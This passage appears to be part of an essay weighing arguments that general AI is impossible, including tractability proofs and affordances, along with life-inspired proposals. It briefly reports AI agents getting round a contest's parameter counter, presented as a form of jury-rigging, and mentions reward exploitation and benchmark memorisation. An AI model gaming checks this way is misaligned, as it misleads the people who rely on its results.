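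Their 2026 essay adds the prediction that fresh test material will expose machines' inability to handle sequences of text that weren't in their training data. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to open Erdős conjectures count against this, as do the programs that language models wrote to play Lehmann's unpublished games. A defender can answer that mathematics and grid games have fixed rules, so they aren't complex systems. The prediction then remains defensible for open-ended settings, but this answer concedes to machines much of what people call intelligence.

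Landgrebe and Smith's warning against trusting test scores is better supported. OpenAI examined 138 programming problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark that a strong model had often failed to solve, and found flawed tests or descriptions in 59.4% of them. Tests that reject correct programs lower scores, but models could also reproduce some published solutions from memory, which raises them. Leading models scored over 70% on this benchmark but about 23% on a newer one with unpublished code when it was released in 2025, partly because the new tasks were harder. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests are not evidence that general intelligence is impossible.

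### Whether intelligence could arise without a plan

Landgrebe and Smith also reject the idea that people who can't design a mind could set up a process that produces one. They take Chalmers to assume, in his second premise, that evolution and human activity are equivalent. They argue that intelligence arose from the drive to survive and reproduce, through an immense series of mostly chance events, and that nobody knows how to build that drive or how to imitate evolutionary pressure outside artificial conditions such as a Petri dish. They also consider evolution more complex than intelligent life, so anyone who could imitate evolution could more easily imitate intelligence directly.

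Chalmers only needs engineers to be able to get the same result as evolution, not to use an equivalent process. Evolution is a difficult case for Landgrebe and Smith, because selection produced insects and people without a mathematical model of either. The lack of a model therefore can't by itself prevent intelligence from arising.

The argument about the drive to survive reverses the order of events. Selection favoured whatever made organisms survive and reproduce, so nobody had to install the drive first. People can also set up selection without knowing where it will lead, as Sims did when his simulated walkers evolved to fall over. And a process can be much simpler than its product, as Nielsen's short training program was simpler than the network it trained.

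Repeating evolution might take an impractical amount of computation, and observer selection effects mean that the evolution of intelligence on Earth may have been a fluke. These are serious reasons to doubt that anyone will repeat it, but they don't make it impossible.

### A proof that learning to be human-like is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant much more than Landgrebe and Smith do. They accept for the sake of argument that thinking is computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists. They claim to have proved that nobody can find one by learning from data in a realistic time:

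1. Building human-like AI by machine learning means solving a problem they call AI-by-Learning.
2. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would also provide a fast method for another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method.
4. So there is no fast way to build human-like AI by machine learning.

A method counts as fast, or tractable, if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, n. If a method takes n² steps, a problem of size 100 takes 10,000. If it takes 2ⁿ, the same problem takes about 10³⁰. A problem is intractable if no method is fast on every case of it. Small or special cases may still be easy. (Like most results of this kind, the proof relies on an assumption that nearly all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, that some problems whose answers are quick to check have no quick solution.)

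In AI-by-Learning, an imaginary engineer called Dr. Ingenia can collect perfect examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Here n is the length of the description of a situation. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and has to find a program below a certain size that satisfies:

chance of human-like behaviour ≥ (human-like behaviours ÷ possible behaviours) + a small margin

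If two of eight possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 25% of the time. A program has to beat chance by some margin. This margin can shrink as the length of the situation, n, grows, but no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of n. If the margin is 1/n² and n is 100, the program needs to succeed only 25.01% of the time. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program reliably. Van Rooij and colleagues set the standard this low so that the real task could only be harder.

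Perfect-vs-Chance concerns strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled 0 or 1. We are guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which, and the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable.

To connect the two problems, van Rooij and colleagues imagine that Ingenia has a fast learning method. They give it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, then test the resulting program on new strings. They repeat this several times and keep the best program. If the best program beats chance, a perfect predictor must exist, and otherwise there almost certainly isn't one. A fast method for Ingenia's problem would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible.

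Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the meaning of the data changes during the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the data as examples of human behaviour, but their proof requires a method that works on any data a fast process could generate. A method might learn human behaviour well but fail on Hirahara's strings.

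To show that the proof goes wrong, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the task of sorting images into bright and dark ones. The same proof would imply that this task is intractable, although a program can do it just by averaging the brightness of the pixels. Similarly, no known method quickly solves every timetabling problem, but a school with three teachers can write its timetable in an afternoon.

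Human behaviour has structure that a learner can use. For example, people's chess moves nearly always follow the rules of chess. A network with a suitable inductive bias might learn such behaviour even though no network can learn everything. Some processes, such as the functions cryptographers use to scramble messages, produce data that seem impossible to learn from, but nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour is like that.

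One possible defence is that people can carry out any algorithm, including one that scrambles messages, so their behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper to do this. The task may become easy if the data include their working, and although it is impossible if the data leave out a secret key, we learn little about human thought from that. He also discusses a defence he attributes to the paper and to van Rooij herself, that the proof covers only data a fast process can generate. That restriction still allows data unlike anything people produce.

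Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that it is learnable. His objection is enough to defeat the claim of a proof, because the argument lacks a step connecting Hirahara's strings to human behaviour.

Test results don't easily settle the matter either. Van Rooij and colleagues call existing systems "decoys" and say that anyone who finds one very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. Yet trained systems do far better than chance at some things people do, such as reading handwritten digits. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that digits are simple and that training fails as situations get longer. But the theorem doesn't specify a length at which training must fail, and people only face situations of limited length.

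### Whether the theorem would rule out evolution

Even if the theorem held for human behaviour, it wouldn't directly count against evolution. Ingenia has to match behaviour that already exists, but evolution never had to. Natural selection produced creatures that survived, and "human-like" later came to mean whatever some of them did.

Evolution didn't have to imitate people, so the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues doesn't imply that people can't exist. Engineers don't have to imitate people either. A machine that proves theorems or plays Go in its own way isn't solving AI-by-Learning, so the theorem could at most rule out human-like behaviour learned from data. It would not rule out human-level ability reached by another route, although van Rooij and colleagues claim to have ruled out both.

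Children learn within a few years to speak and behave like the people around them, which they couldn't do if every method of learning human behaviour were intractable. Presumably they are born with an inductive bias that suits the task. If so, the task might also be tractable for a machine with the right bias, and the hard part would be finding that bias.

Evolution did find a suitable bias, and it fits in the genome. Evolution's search might also be intractable, and van Rooij and colleagues cite work by Patricia Rich and others that uses the same mathematics to assess claims about what could have evolved. However, if finding a suitable bias were intractable for both evolution and engineers, our existence would have to be due to luck, an enormous amount of searching, or some special feature that made the problem easier than the worst case. Engineers might be able to use that feature too.

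### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, start from everyday improvisation. People use screwdrivers to turn screws, but also to open paint tins, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. An engine block can be a paperweight or the chassis of a tractor. It can hold wine bottles in its cylinders, and its corners can crack coconuts. Psychologists call such opportunities affordances. They depend on what an agent wants as well as on the object. Roli and colleagues argue:

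1. General intelligence requires finding new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of a thing in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. A program can find only what follows from the objects, properties and rules it was given.
4. So no program can have general intelligence.

A planning program that represents engine blocks only as paperweights will never use one to crack open a coconut. To do so, it would need the information that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable object against such a corner breaks it, and that coconuts are breakable. Roli and colleagues compare a program's world to Lego, in which fixed bricks can be combined in a huge number of ways. A person can also bring sticky tape and a cutter, which makes it impossible to list all the possible pieces.

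This is a good description of a hand-written planner and of Lenat's trouble with discovery programs, but it fits trained networks less well. A language model learns from text that engine blocks are heavy and hard, and that coconuts crack, without anyone giving it a list of their properties.

The model's arithmetic is still fixed and its output must be a sequence of tokens, but this hardly limits what it can express. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words. Some of them describe uses that nobody has thought of, just as people can write down new ideas with a fixed alphabet. Roli and colleagues could object that these sequences only combine old pieces in new ways, but so does one of their own examples of human improvisation, in which someone plugs a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and duct tape.

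Roli and colleagues state that "algorithms cannot jury-rig", but by 2026 there were cases that looked a lot like jury-rigging. The AI agents that reported a one-parameter adder had found a way round the contest's parameter counter. An OpenAI model brought an unexpected branch of mathematics to Erdős's problem about points one unit apart, which also bears on Roli and colleagues' claim that mathematical insight isn't algorithmic. These cases involve code and mathematics, and don't show that a robot could repair an unfamiliar ceiling with whatever was at hand.

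Roli and colleagues also base their conclusion on the claim that programs have nothing at stake and so don't want anything. An organism constantly makes and repairs its own parts, so some things are good for it and others bad. That gives it goals, which make some features of its surroundings relevant. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023), by one of Roli's coauthors, develops this argument into the claim that artificial agents aren't proper agents and won't become so.

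*How Organisms Come to Know the World* also says that a program's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, with no contribution from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the online discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objects that a language model's weights and the text in its context are such a history, and that the phrase is an obscure way of saying "memory". This is a fair reply to the point about inputs, but it doesn't address self-maintenance, because a language model doesn't build or repair the computer it runs on.

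But solving a problem may not require having a stake in it. A plumber can improvise a repair to a customer's ceiling without caring about the ceiling. The plumber does care about other things, such as getting paid, but Roli and colleagues would have to show that the improvising depends on caring about them. Otherwise, self-maintenance may explain why organisms are agents in a sense that programs aren't, without limiting how well programs can perform.

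### Cultivating life-like machines

Roli and colleagues aim their argument at anything equivalent to a general-purpose computer, including a robot controlled by one, but they don't rule out every artificial system. Two proposals from 2026 share much of their diagnosis, that current AI lacks something living things have, but present it as a reason to build AI differently.

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means, and find it in bodies as well as brains. When experimenters grew tadpoles with eyes on their tails, the eyes connected to the spinal cord rather than the brain, yet the tadpoles could still learn from what they saw. In newts, a cross-section of a kidney tubule normally contains 8 to 10 cells. When experimenters enlarged the cells, a change evolution had not prepared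 newts for, fewer cells formed the tubule, and in the extreme case a single cell bent around on itself to form it.

They recommend that engineers build machines from active parts that assemble themselves, pursue goals at several scales, signal to one another and keep rebuilding their abilities. They also want machines to exploit the physical limits of their bodies. Like Roli and colleagues, they contrast recombining known ingredients with the way life changes the range of possibilities itself, but they think engineers can learn from how life does it. (Levin's laboratory receives research funding from a company that hopes to develop AI inspired by biology.)

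The tadpole and newt experiments are good evidence that living tissue can solve problems it has never encountered, but weaker evidence that engineers can make something similar, because the experimenters started with cells that had already evolved the necessary abilities. Making parts with those abilities from scratch may be most of the work.

Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, proposes to grow intelligence inside a computer, with the researcher acting as a forester rather than a bridge engineer. In this scheme, called RECLAIM, small programs change at random and compete for a limited supply of computational energy, and those that process information efficiently enough persist. Because there is no gradient or reward, Zare argues, the programs can't learn to exploit a badly specified reward the way Sims's creatures did.

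Zare admits that the rule for distributing energy is itself a designed selection criterion. Programs could survive under that rule without becoming recognisably intelligent. Zare cites Tierra and Avida, earlier digital worlds in which self-copying programs evolved parasitism and cooperation. Those experiments confirm that selection works in software, but they didn't produce anything that reasons. The claim that RECLAIM would produce reasoning by analogy and motives of its own is a prediction.

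The scheme would also take a lot of computation, because a random change typically improves a large network far less than a gradient step does. Giving up gradients therefore brings back the problem of how much computation repeating evolution would take.

Roli and colleagues would reject RECLAIM in any case because its units are programs, and they think open-ended evolution in software cannot succeed. Zare follows Campbell in holding that variation and selection work in any material. A simulated organism's solution to a problem is just as useful as a physical organism's. Whether the simulated organism has anything at stake is a harder question, and higher test scores won't settle it. Machines made of physical parts that build and repair one another, as Pezzulo and Levin suggest, might satisfy Roli and colleagues' condition for agency, but such machines would be closer to organisms than to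 computers.
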